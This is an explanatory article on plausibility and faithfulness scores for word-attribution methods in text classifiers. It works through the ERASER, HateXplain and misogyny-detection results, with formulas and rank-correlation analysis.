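# Plausibility Scores and Faithfulness Scores of the Same Attribution Methods: How Far They Come Apart

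## How plausibility and faithfulness scores are computed

An attribution method scores each word of an input for its importance to one prediction of a model. For example, a sentiment classifier reads a film review and returns the probability that the review is positive. If it returns 0.90 for the sentence "Spielberg directs a moving story", an attribution method scores how much each of the five words contributed to that 0.90. Software usually displays these scores as a heat map over the text.

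Developers want such scores because a classifier can give correct labels for bad reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. The attribution put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers learned not to trust the classifier because the highlighted words made no sense as reasons for a label.

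Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Researchers therefore grade the methods in two ways. A plausibility score measures how well an attribution matches the human rationale, meaning the words that annotators marked as the reason for the label. A faithfulness score measures how well the attribution reflects what the model relied on, usually by deleting words and recording the change in the output. In the newsgroup case, annotators would have given the useful attribution a very low plausibility score.

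### Where the distinction comes from

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished "descriptive" explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which are less accurate because they are adapted to the user's knowledge and preferences. Herman worried that if researchers rate methods by how people respond to them, the methods that fit people's expectations will score best, journals will publish those methods, and later researchers will copy them. The field could then drift towards persuasive explanations without anyone intending it. This is a position paper with no experiments, so it does not measure whether the drift occurs.

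Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) used these terms and cited Herman and a 2019 paper by Wiegreffe and Pinter for the distinction. As far as Jacovi and Goldberg knew, "faithful interpretability" went back to work by Harrington and colleagues in 1985, and they believed it was already the most common name. They illustrated the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who sees one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge then acts on reasons that did not produce the prediction.

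Jacovi and Goldberg drew two rules from this for testing faithfulness. People should not judge an explanation's quality, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The test should also not use human-provided correct labels, since wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. They also warned against taking better user performance as evidence of faithfulness. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlights would not show how the model reached its predictions.

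Common plausibility scores measure only how well an attribution matches an annotator's marks, which is narrower than whether it convinces a reader. Common faithfulness scores measure how the output changes when parts of the input are deleted, which does not show the model's reasoning process directly. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these deletion tests rely on what they call the linearity assumption, which they do not endorse. It holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The assumption fails if, for example, a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and either word is enough for the classifier. Deleting one of them then changes nothing, even though the classifier uses both.

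### The families of attribution method

Attention weights come ready-made from inside the model. An attention layer combines the model's internal vectors for the words into a weighted sum, and researchers read off the weights as importance scores. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give the weight of word $i$ as

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp e_i}{\sum_k \exp e_k}$$

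where $e_i$ is a number that the model computes from the vector at position $i$. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Their objection is that the vector at the position of "moving" may already contain information from neighbouring words, so a high weight there need not mean that the word itself mattered. In addition, the weights describe only one point in the computation. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, and often found no correlation with the gradient scores. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained classifiers and found a looser connection than a flat rejection would imply: attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe guide. Most of this debate concerned small recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Transformers,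 the architecture of today's language models, have many, so anyone who uses attention as an explanation must also decide which layer to read.

Gradient methods start from the fact that a neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding $x_i$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)$ gives the rate at which the score $f_c$ for class $c$ changes as each of those numbers changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed this for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) under the name of saliency maps, and Li and colleagues brought it to text in 2016. For a word the result is a vector and not a single score, with 768 entries in the standard version of BERT, a widely used Transformer. There are two common ways to reduce the vector $g_i$ with $d$ entries to one number, the mean and the L2 norm (its length):

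$$s_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij} \qquad\qquad s_i^{L2} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij}^2}$$

The choice between averaging the entries of a word's gradient and taking their L2 norm can reverse a ranking. Suppose one word has the gradient (0.6, −0.6) and another has (0.1, 0.1). The mean gives scores of 0 and 0.1, which ranks the second word higher, while the L2 norm gives 0.85 and 0.14, which ranks the first word much higher. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, ran each of their gradient methods with both the mean and the L2 norm, and suspected that averaging over so many entries smooths out the differences between words.

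Input×gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding. Bastings and Filippova distinguish the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity (how much the output would change if the word's embedding changed), from the product, which measures saliency (an estimate of how much the word contributed to the output). Averaging the products into one score per word keeps the sign, which separates words that raise the class score from words that lower it. The L2 norm discards the sign, so a word that counts against the prediction can rank as high as one that supports it.

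Integrated gradients deal with a weakness of both methods, namely that a gradient can be close to zero at the input even though the word made a large difference. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, because the curve has flattened by then. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $b$ to the real input. In practice the calculation uses $m$ steps, typically between 20 and 300:

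$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

With enough steps, the word scores sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness. For text, the baseline is often an embedding of zeros, though some researchers use a row of mask tokens, and this choice affects the scores. For example, for the function $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly between the two inputs, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives it all to $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as correct relative to their baselines.

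Guided backpropagation passes back only non-negative gradients at every ReLU, a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. It produces clean maps for image classifiers, but Sarpong and Commey report that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random values, the maps looked much the same. A map that barely depends on what the model has learned cannot explain the model, even if it looks sensible.

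Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the model. Occlusion replaces one word with a neutral value, usually zero, and records the change:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$$

An input of $n$ words requires $n+1$ runs of the model. Because occlusion always starts from the full text, it misses words that have a substitute elsewhere in the input, as with "superb" and "wonderful" above. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging a word's effect over every possible set of other words. If $N$ is the set of all $d$ words and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present, the score of word $i$ is

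$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The number of subsets grows from 32 for a five-word sentence to more than a billion for a thirty-word sentence. Shapley sampling therefore draws a limited number of random orderings, adds the words one at a time in each ordering, and averages the change in the output when word $i$ is added.

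LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed, and obtains the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each copy $z$. It then fits a linear model $g$ in which every word is either present or absent, choosing the coefficients that minimise

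$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words remain, $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. At most $K$ words can have a non-zero coefficient, and those coefficients are the attribution scores. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression with different weights, which make the coefficients equal to Shapley values if the regression covers every subset. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input. LIME and Kernel SHAP are both still used, for example on large language models in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026).

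### Scoring the match with people

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with human rationales and proposed a standard set of scores for them. The simplest treats the attribution as a selection of words. If $A$ is the set of selected words and $H$ the set that people marked, then

$$P = \frac{|A\cap H|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A\cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{token F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

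Precision $P$ is the share of words selected by the method that people also marked, and recall $R$ is the share of words marked by people that the method also selected. Most attribution methods rank words, so token F1 requires a cut-off for how many of the top words count as selected.

Average precision (AP) uses the whole ranking. Let $P(k)$ be the precision among the top $k$ words, and let $h_k$ be 1 if people marked the word at rank $k$ and 0 otherwise. Then

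$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(k)\,h_k$$

If people marked two words and a method ranks them first and fourth, average precision (AP) is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. DeYoung and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the same information. Atanasova and colleagues average AP over all inputs to get mean average precision (MAP). *LIME-LLM* (2026), which replaces LIME's broken sentences with fluent rewrites, uses the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) for the same purpose.

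These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. In Atanasova and colleagues' data, random scores get a MAP of 0.573 on tweets, where people marked about half the words, and 0.079 on long film reviews, where they marked about 7%. An AP of 0.5 would therefore be below chance on the tweets but well above it on the reviews.

The human marks also have limits. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It ranged from 0.62 on a set of yes/no questions to 0.85 on a fact-checking set. Some annotators also stopped once they had marked enough evidence to justify the label, so a method can lose points for finding good evidence that nobody marked. According to *LIME-LLM*, methods that spread importance over a phrase also score lower on token-level precision than gradient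 methods that pick out a single word.

Each attribution explains a particular class, and Atanasova and colleagues compute MAP from attributions for the correct label. When the classifier is wrong, this plausibility score is based on an explanation for a class the classifier did not choose.

### Scoring the effect of deletion

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two faithfulness scores, both of which use the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability of the predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and $r$ for the top-ranked words. Then

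$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's prediction when the top-ranked words are removed. A large drop suggests that those words mattered. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, and a small drop is better because it means that they nearly reproduce the prediction on their own. Either score can be negative. For comprehensiveness, this means that removing the top-ranked words raised the probability.

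Both scores depend on how many words $r$ contains. One option in *ERASER* is to use the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, which means that this version of the faithfulness score borrows a number from the annotators. The other option is to average over several lengths. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\bigl[m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r_k)_j\bigr]$$

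$B$ is the set of five shares, and $r_k$ contains the words up to the $k$-th share. For comprehensiveness, the $k=0$ term is the untouched text, so its drop is zero. If the drops at the five shares are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, their sum is 1.27 and the AOPC is 1.27/6 = 0.21. The sufficiency version keeps the words in $r_k$ instead of deleting them.

Each share covers fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) in a short text than in a long one. The film reviews in *ERASER* average 774 tokens, so the top 1% is about eight tokens. Its sentence-pair dataset, e-SNLI, averages 16, so 1% is about a sixth of a token and 5% is still less than one, which makes the score depend on how the software rounds. DeYoung and colleagues also report AOPC for random rankings. This comparison is necessary because deleting half of a text often reduces the model's confidence, whichever half is deleted. Some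 of that drop may occur because the shortened text is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data.

Atanasova and colleagues avoid choosing a few shares. They mask 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100% of the words in order of decreasing importance, and measure the model's performance on the whole test set at each step. Their formula is the area under the curve of lost performance,

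$$\text{AUC-TP} = \text{AUC}\Bigl(\bigl\{\bigl(i,\; P_0 - P_i\bigr)\bigr\}\Bigr), \qquad i = 0, 10, \ldots, 100$$

where $P_i$ is performance with $i$% of the words masked. On that formula a higher number would be better. Their results table, however, treats lower numbers as better, which fits the area under the remaining performance $P_i$: a good ranking makes performance collapse early and leaves little area beneath the curve. Readers who compare the formula with the table need to know this, or they will read the ranking upside down.

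Comprehensiveness registers any loss of probability, even from 0.99 to 0.80, whereas the masking curve tracks task performance, which in classification changes only when a predicted label changes. Performance also depends on the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of faithfulness tests. Recent work tends to report several of these measures together. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency alongside deletion curves and infidelity, the squared error between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change.

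### One sentence, two winners

This invented example shows how plausibility and faithfulness scores can conflict on a single input. The classifier gives "Spielberg directs a moving story" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and annotators marked only "moving". The probability falls to 0.80 without "moving" and to 0.40 without "Spielberg". It is 0.55 with only "moving" and 0.85 with only "Spielberg". Method A ranks "moving" first, while Method B ranks "Spielberg" first and "moving" second. For the deletion scores, $r$ is the single top-ranked word.

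| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked word | moving | Spielberg |
| Average precision (higher is better) | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |

Method A does better than Method B on plausibility and worse on both faithfulness scores. The classifier has apparently learned that Spielberg's films get good reviews, and only Method B ranks his name highest. Most readers would still prefer Method A's output, because "moving" is a reason to call a review positive and a director's name is not. Someone who relied on it would be surprised when the classifier misclassified a hostile review of a Spielberg film.

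The conflict between the two scores depends on the classifier as much as on the methods. If the model had relied on "moving", Method A would have scored better on every line of the table. Plausibility and faithfulness scores will tend to agree when a model relies on the words that people would use, and a study of such models may find little conflict for that reason alone.

The plausibility gap between the methods also depends on the score used and the number of words selected. With one selected word, token F1 is 1 for Method A and 0 for Method B, a wider gap than AP shows. With two, the methods tie at 0.67, because each selection contains "moving" and one unmarked word. Occlusion scores a word by the same subtraction as comprehensiveness, with only that word removed. It would give 0.50 to "Spielberg" and 0.10 to "moving", ranking them in the same order as Method B.

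### Three claims behind "the scores dissociate"

Researchers who report that plausibility and faithfulness scores dissociate may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One claim is that a different method ranks first on each score, as in the Spielberg example. This matters to a developer who will use only one method. But the claim doesn't cover how the lower-ranked methods compare, and a tiny difference in score between the top methods can be enough to make it true.

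Another claim is that the two rankings of methods have a low correlation. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ methods without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$. The result is +1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the scores, so it does not require the relation between them to be a straight line, as Pearson's coefficient does. Atanasova and colleagues chose it for that reason in their own tests of whether similar model behaviour leads to similar explanations. One precaution applies when sufficiency is among the scores. Lower is better there, so its ranking must start from the lowest value, or agreement will show up as a negative correlation.

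Plausibility and faithfulness can disagree on the best method without having a low rank correlation, and vice versa. Suppose five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on plausibility and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on faithfulness. The best method differs, but the squared rank differences sum to 2, so $\rho$ is 0.9. If the faithfulness ranks are 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 instead, the same method is best on both, but the squared differences sum to 20 and $\rho$ is 0. A developer who chose by plausibility would get the second most faithful method in the first case. In the second case, they would get the most faithful one, but plausibility wouldn't help them choose among the other four.

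The remaining claim is about models or single inputs rather than methods. A researcher can hold the attribution method fixed and check whether the models with high plausibility scores also have high faithfulness scores. Atanasova and colleagues report that they do not necessarily, and conclude that the two properties are separate. This result does not show whether the more plausible of two methods is the less faithful one on a given model. For example, a model whose confidence drops sharply after any deletion will have high comprehensiveness under every method, but the methods may rank in the same order as on other models.

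Correlations across inputs have a similar problem. Short texts tend to have a larger share of marked words, which raises AP, and each word may contribute more to the prediction, which raises the effect of deleting one. The two scores could then be correlated because of text length, regardless of the quality of the attributions. Readers therefore need to know the unit of comparison, meaning the thing whose scores a study correlates, to interpret its coefficient.

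The number of units matters as well, and many comparisons of methods have very few. *ERASER* compares three. Three methods have only six possible orders, and if the plausibility ranking is 1, 2, 3, the possible results are these:

| Faithfulness ranks | Sum of squared differences | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 or 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 2 | 6 | −0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | −1 |

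With only three methods, the correlation between the two rankings cannot be zero. If the two scores were unrelated and every order were equally likely, the rankings would be exact reversals one time in six, and the two scores would rank different methods first two times in three. With five methods, an exact reversal would occur by chance once in 120 times. Repeating the three-method comparison on more datasets makes a chance result less likely, but the repetitions are not independent, because they always use the same methods and often share a model architecture. They also cannot show whether a fourth method would fit the pattern.

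## The ERASER benchmark: attention, gradients and LIME ranked two ways

Researchers had been testing explanations of text classifiers on different datasets with different metrics, which made their results hard to compare. DeYoung and colleagues built the ERASER benchmark to fix this, and published plausibility and faithfulness scores for three attribution methods on each of its seven datasets. Each dataset has its own model, and all three methods explain that model, so any difference in their scores within a dataset comes from the methods.

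### Seven datasets, one model each

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | Model's task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome, according to an article on a clinical trial? | 4,761 | 0.429 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a Wikipedia text | 3,583 | 0.471 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | 0.970 |
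| FEVER | Does a source text support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.870 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage true? | 303 | 0.655 |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 28 | 0.487 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 16 | 0.960 |

The task score is accuracy for CoS-E and the F1 score for the other datasets.

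The human rationales also differ in how much text annotators marked at a time. They marked phrases in Movie Reviews, one or two words at a time in e-SNLI, and whole sentences in most of the other datasets. In BoolQ the average marked passage is about 110 tokens long. In e-SNLI, if the second sentence of a pair neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, annotators could mark words only in the second. A method that highlights a word in the first sentence of such a pair therefore gets a lower plausibility score, even if the model relied on that word.

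For five of the datasets, the model passes the text through BERT and then through an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads word by word. A single attention layer combines the results. The LSTM lets the model handle texts longer than BERT's limit of 512 tokens. The texts in Evidence Inference and BoolQ were still too long, so DeYoung and colleagues replaced BERT with GloVe, a fixed list of word vectors, for those two datasets. They took the attention scores from the weights of the single attention layer, so they didn't have to choose among BERT's own attention layers. The other two methods are plain gradients and LIME.

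ERASER also includes models that select part of the text and then predict the label from that part alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard these models as faithful by construction and report only how well the selections match the human rationales, so the benchmark has no faithfulness scores to compare with their plausibility scores.

### The published scores

Plausibility in this table is measured by AUPRC, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the AOPC versions. The random rows are averages over ten random rankings of the words.

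| Dataset | Method | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| | Gradients | 0.016 | 0.046 | −0.138 |
| | LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| | Random | 0.014 | −0.001 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.525 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| | Gradients | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
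| | LIME | 0.073 | 0.028 | −0.154 |
| | Random | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | Gradients | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
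| | Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| | LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| | Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| | Gradients | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| | Random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | Gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

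On Movie Reviews, the rankings by AUPRC and by comprehensiveness are exact opposites. Attention matches the human rationales best, with an AUPRC of 0.417, followed by gradients at 0.385 and LIME at 0.280, which is hardly better than a random ranking. On comprehensiveness, LIME leads with 0.187, ahead of gradients at 0.142 and attention at 0.129. These comprehensiveness scores are averages (AOPC) that include a zero for the untouched text. Without that zero, deleting the top-ranked words lowers the probability of the predicted class by an average of 22 percentage points for LIME, 17 for gradients, 15 for attention and 7 for a random ranking.

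Attention has the highest plausibility score (AUPRC) of the three methods on five of the seven datasets, with LIME ahead on FEVER and e-SNLI. Its comprehensiveness is the lowest of the three on all seven. DeYoung and colleagues read this as support for earlier findings that attention "may provide plausible, but not faithful, explanation". They also point out that LIME does well on faithfulness. It has the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on every dataset except Evidence Inference, where gradients lead on both.

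Attention beats gradients on sufficiency in five of the seven datasets, although only by 0.009 to 0.015. The judgement that attention is the least faithful of the three methods therefore depends mainly on comprehensiveness.

### Rank correlations between the scores

The correlations below were calculated from the published table and do not appear in the original paper. They leave out the random rankings and treat lower sufficiency as better. Each ranking lists the best method first, with A for attention, G for gradients and L for LIME.

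| Dataset | Order by AUPRC | Order by comprehensiveness | Order by sufficiency | ρ, AUPRC and comprehensiveness | ρ, AUPRC and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | A, G, L | G, L, A | G, L, A | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| BoolQ | A, L, G | L, G, A | L, A, G | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Movie Reviews | A, G, L | L, G, A | L, A, G | −1 | −0.5 |
| FEVER | L, A, G | L, G, A | L, A, G | +0.5 | +1 |
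| MultiRC | A, G, L | L, G, A | L, A, G | −1 | −0.5 |
| CoS-E | A, G, L | L, G, A | L, A, G | −1 | −0.5 |
| e-SNLI | L, G, A | L, G, A | L, G, A | +1 | +1 |
| Mean | | | | −0.36 | +0.07 |

Five of the seven correlations between plausibility and comprehensiveness are negative, and in three of those the two rankings are exactly reversed. With sufficiency, four are negative and three are positive, and the mean is close to zero. The experiment suggests that plausibility conflicts moderately with faithfulness as measured by comprehensiveness, but has no overall relation to faithfulness as measured by sufficiency.

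The order by comprehensiveness is the same on every dataset except Evidence Inference, so the correlations differ mainly because the order by AUPRC changes. Classifier quality does not explain the difference. The models for Movie Reviews and e-SNLI both score above 0.95 on their tasks, but the correlation is −1 for Movie Reviews and +1 for e-SNLI.

With only three methods, tiny differences in score can change a correlation coefficient substantially. On BoolQ, LIME has an AUPRC of 0.073 and gradients have 0.072. If the two swapped ranks, the correlation with comprehensiveness would go from −0.5 to −1. On Movie Reviews, LIME beats attention on sufficiency by 0.004, and swapping their ranks would change the correlation from −0.5 to +0.5.

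Some of the reversals could also be due to chance. If plausibility and comprehensiveness were unrelated, three or more exact reversals in seven independent datasets would occur about one time in ten. These seven datasets are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

### Comparison with random rankings

Some of the rankings in the table mean little because the scores behind them are no better than random. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, gradients and LIME both have an AUPRC within 0.002 of the random level, so which of them ranks second in plausibility is due to noise.

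The high AUPRC of attention on those two datasets may also be misleading. Suppose a method gives every word the same score. The precision-recall curve then has only two points. At recall 0, software usually sets precision to 1 by convention, and at recall 1, precision equals the share $p$ of words that people marked. A straight line between these points encloses an area of

$$\frac{1+p}{2}$$

Attention's scores on Evidence Inference and BoolQ may be nearly flat, meaning that every token gets almost the same score. On Evidence Inference, people marked about 1.4% of the tokens, so flat scores would give an AUPRC of 0.507, and attention's published AUPRC is 0.506. On BoolQ, people marked about 7%, so flat scores would give about 0.535, and attention's is 0.525. Flat scores would also explain why attention's comprehensiveness on Evidence Inference is almost the same as that of a random ranking.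 This is a conjecture from arithmetic, and confirming it would require the raw scores. Excluding the two datasets changes the overall picture little, since the mean correlation is then −0.3 with comprehensiveness and +0.1 with sufficiency.

The models for these two datasets also perform poorly. A score of 0.471 on yes/no questions is about what random guessing would get. DeYoung and colleagues observe that where models perform badly, the methods tend to differ only marginally in comprehensiveness and sufficiency. No method on either dataset has a comprehensiveness above 0.05. An attribution can be faithful to a bad model, but if the predictions barely depend on any particular words, deleting words can't separate good attributions from poor ones.

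On FEVER, attention is close to random on all three scores, and its AUPRC is slightly below random. LIME is the only method that clearly beats a random ranking on either plausibility or faithfulness. The positive correlation on FEVER therefore comes from the gap between LIME and the other two methods, which mostly do not work.

The contrast is most striking on CoS-E, where LIME's AUPRC of 0.544 is below the random level of 0.594, so a random ranking matches the human rationales better than LIME does. Attention has the highest plausibility score, but it is only 0.012 above random. LIME's comprehensiveness, however, is 0.223, about three times the random level and the highest of the three methods. The model is also weak, with an accuracy of 0.487, though guessing among five answers would give only 0.2.

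The ERASER scores are evidence about how attribution methods behaved on classifiers that are now of historical interest. BERT dates from 2018, and the version researchers commonly used for such classifiers has about 110 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have. An LSTM with one attention layer on top is an even older design.

### Hate speech and misogyny classifiers

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) applied the ERASER metrics to 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, they also highlighted the words that justified the label, an average of about 5.5 per post. The researchers calculated the deletion scores using the top five words instead of averaging over several shares of the words.

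The researchers compared attention with LIME on four models: a recurrent network with an attention layer (BiRNN-Attn), BERT, and a version of each trained to put attention on the words people had marked. The names of the trained versions include "HateXplain". The table includes IOU F1, a plausibility score that counts a selection as a match only if the words it shares with a human rationale make up more than half of all the words in either.

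| Model | Method | IOU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN-Attn | Attention | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| | LIME | 0.162 | 0.650 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| BiRNN-HateXplain | Attention | 0.222 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| | LIME | 0.174 | 0.685 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| | LIME | 0.118 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
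| BERT-HateXplain | Attention | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| | LIME | 0.112 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Mathew and colleagues concluded that LIME was more faithful than attention, as ERASER had found. LIME has better comprehensiveness on three of their four models and better sufficiency on all four. ERASER also found attention more plausible, but the evidence for that is less clear here. By AUPRC, attention is more plausible than LIME on only two models, BERT and BiRNN-HateXplain, and the researchers had trained BiRNN-HateXplain's attention to look plausible. LIME is more faithful on both of these models by sufficiency, but only on BiRNN-HateXplain by comprehensiveness.

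The count changes with the plausibility score, so whether HateXplain repeats the ERASER result depends on which score is used. By IOU F1, attention is more plausible on all four models, although the margin is at most 0.012 on three of them. By this measure, plausibility and comprehensiveness favour different methods on three models, and plausibility and sufficiency do so on all four.

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same posts, compared four methods on plausibility, measured by token F1, and faithfulness, measured by the drop in confidence after deleting the top words. On the English posts, attention had the highest token F1 (0.58), followed by integrated gradients (0.39), input×gradient (0.38) and LIME (0.19). Integrated gradients caused the largest drop (0.72), followed by attention (0.64),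 input×gradient (0.63) and LIME (0.25). LIME came last in both rankings, and the correlation between them was 0.8. On a second dataset, in mixed Hindi and English, LIME was the most plausible method, while input×gradient was the least plausible and caused the largest drop. The correlation there was about −0.3.

Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate model for each attribution method and penalized the model when that method's scores differed from the human rationales. Their results can't be compared directly with ERASER's because each row describes a different model as well as a different method.

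Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) used *ferret*, a software library for comparing attribution methods, to apply the ERASER metrics to a BERT classifier for HateXplain. Plain gradients were the most plausible, followed by SHAP, and the same two methods had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. This is only weak evidence of agreement, because the test was a demonstration of the software on ten posts.

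Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) judged attention more harshly in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*. They trained BERT models on English and Italian tweets and examined individual sentences, judging plausibility themselves and testing faithfulness by deleting one token at a time. They concluded that SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion, an occlusion-based method, were both plausible and faithful, and that attention was neither because the words it highlighted changed across layers and attention heads. They did not use LIME or the ERASER scores, so their results can't be compared number for number with the ERASER rankings.

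One of their examples is the sentence "You are a smart woman", which the classifier wrongly labelled as misogynous. Deleting "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 0.48. SHAP gave "woman" a score of 0.78 and Sampling-and-Occlusion gave it 0.52, while integrated gradients gave it −0.20, meaning that the word counted against the label. The researchers called the first two explanations plausible because they already knew that such classifiers overreact to words for women. ERASER uses a different standard, in which annotators mark reasons for a correct label. If experts judge plausibility by what they expect a biased model to do, plausibility and faithfulness are more likely to agree.

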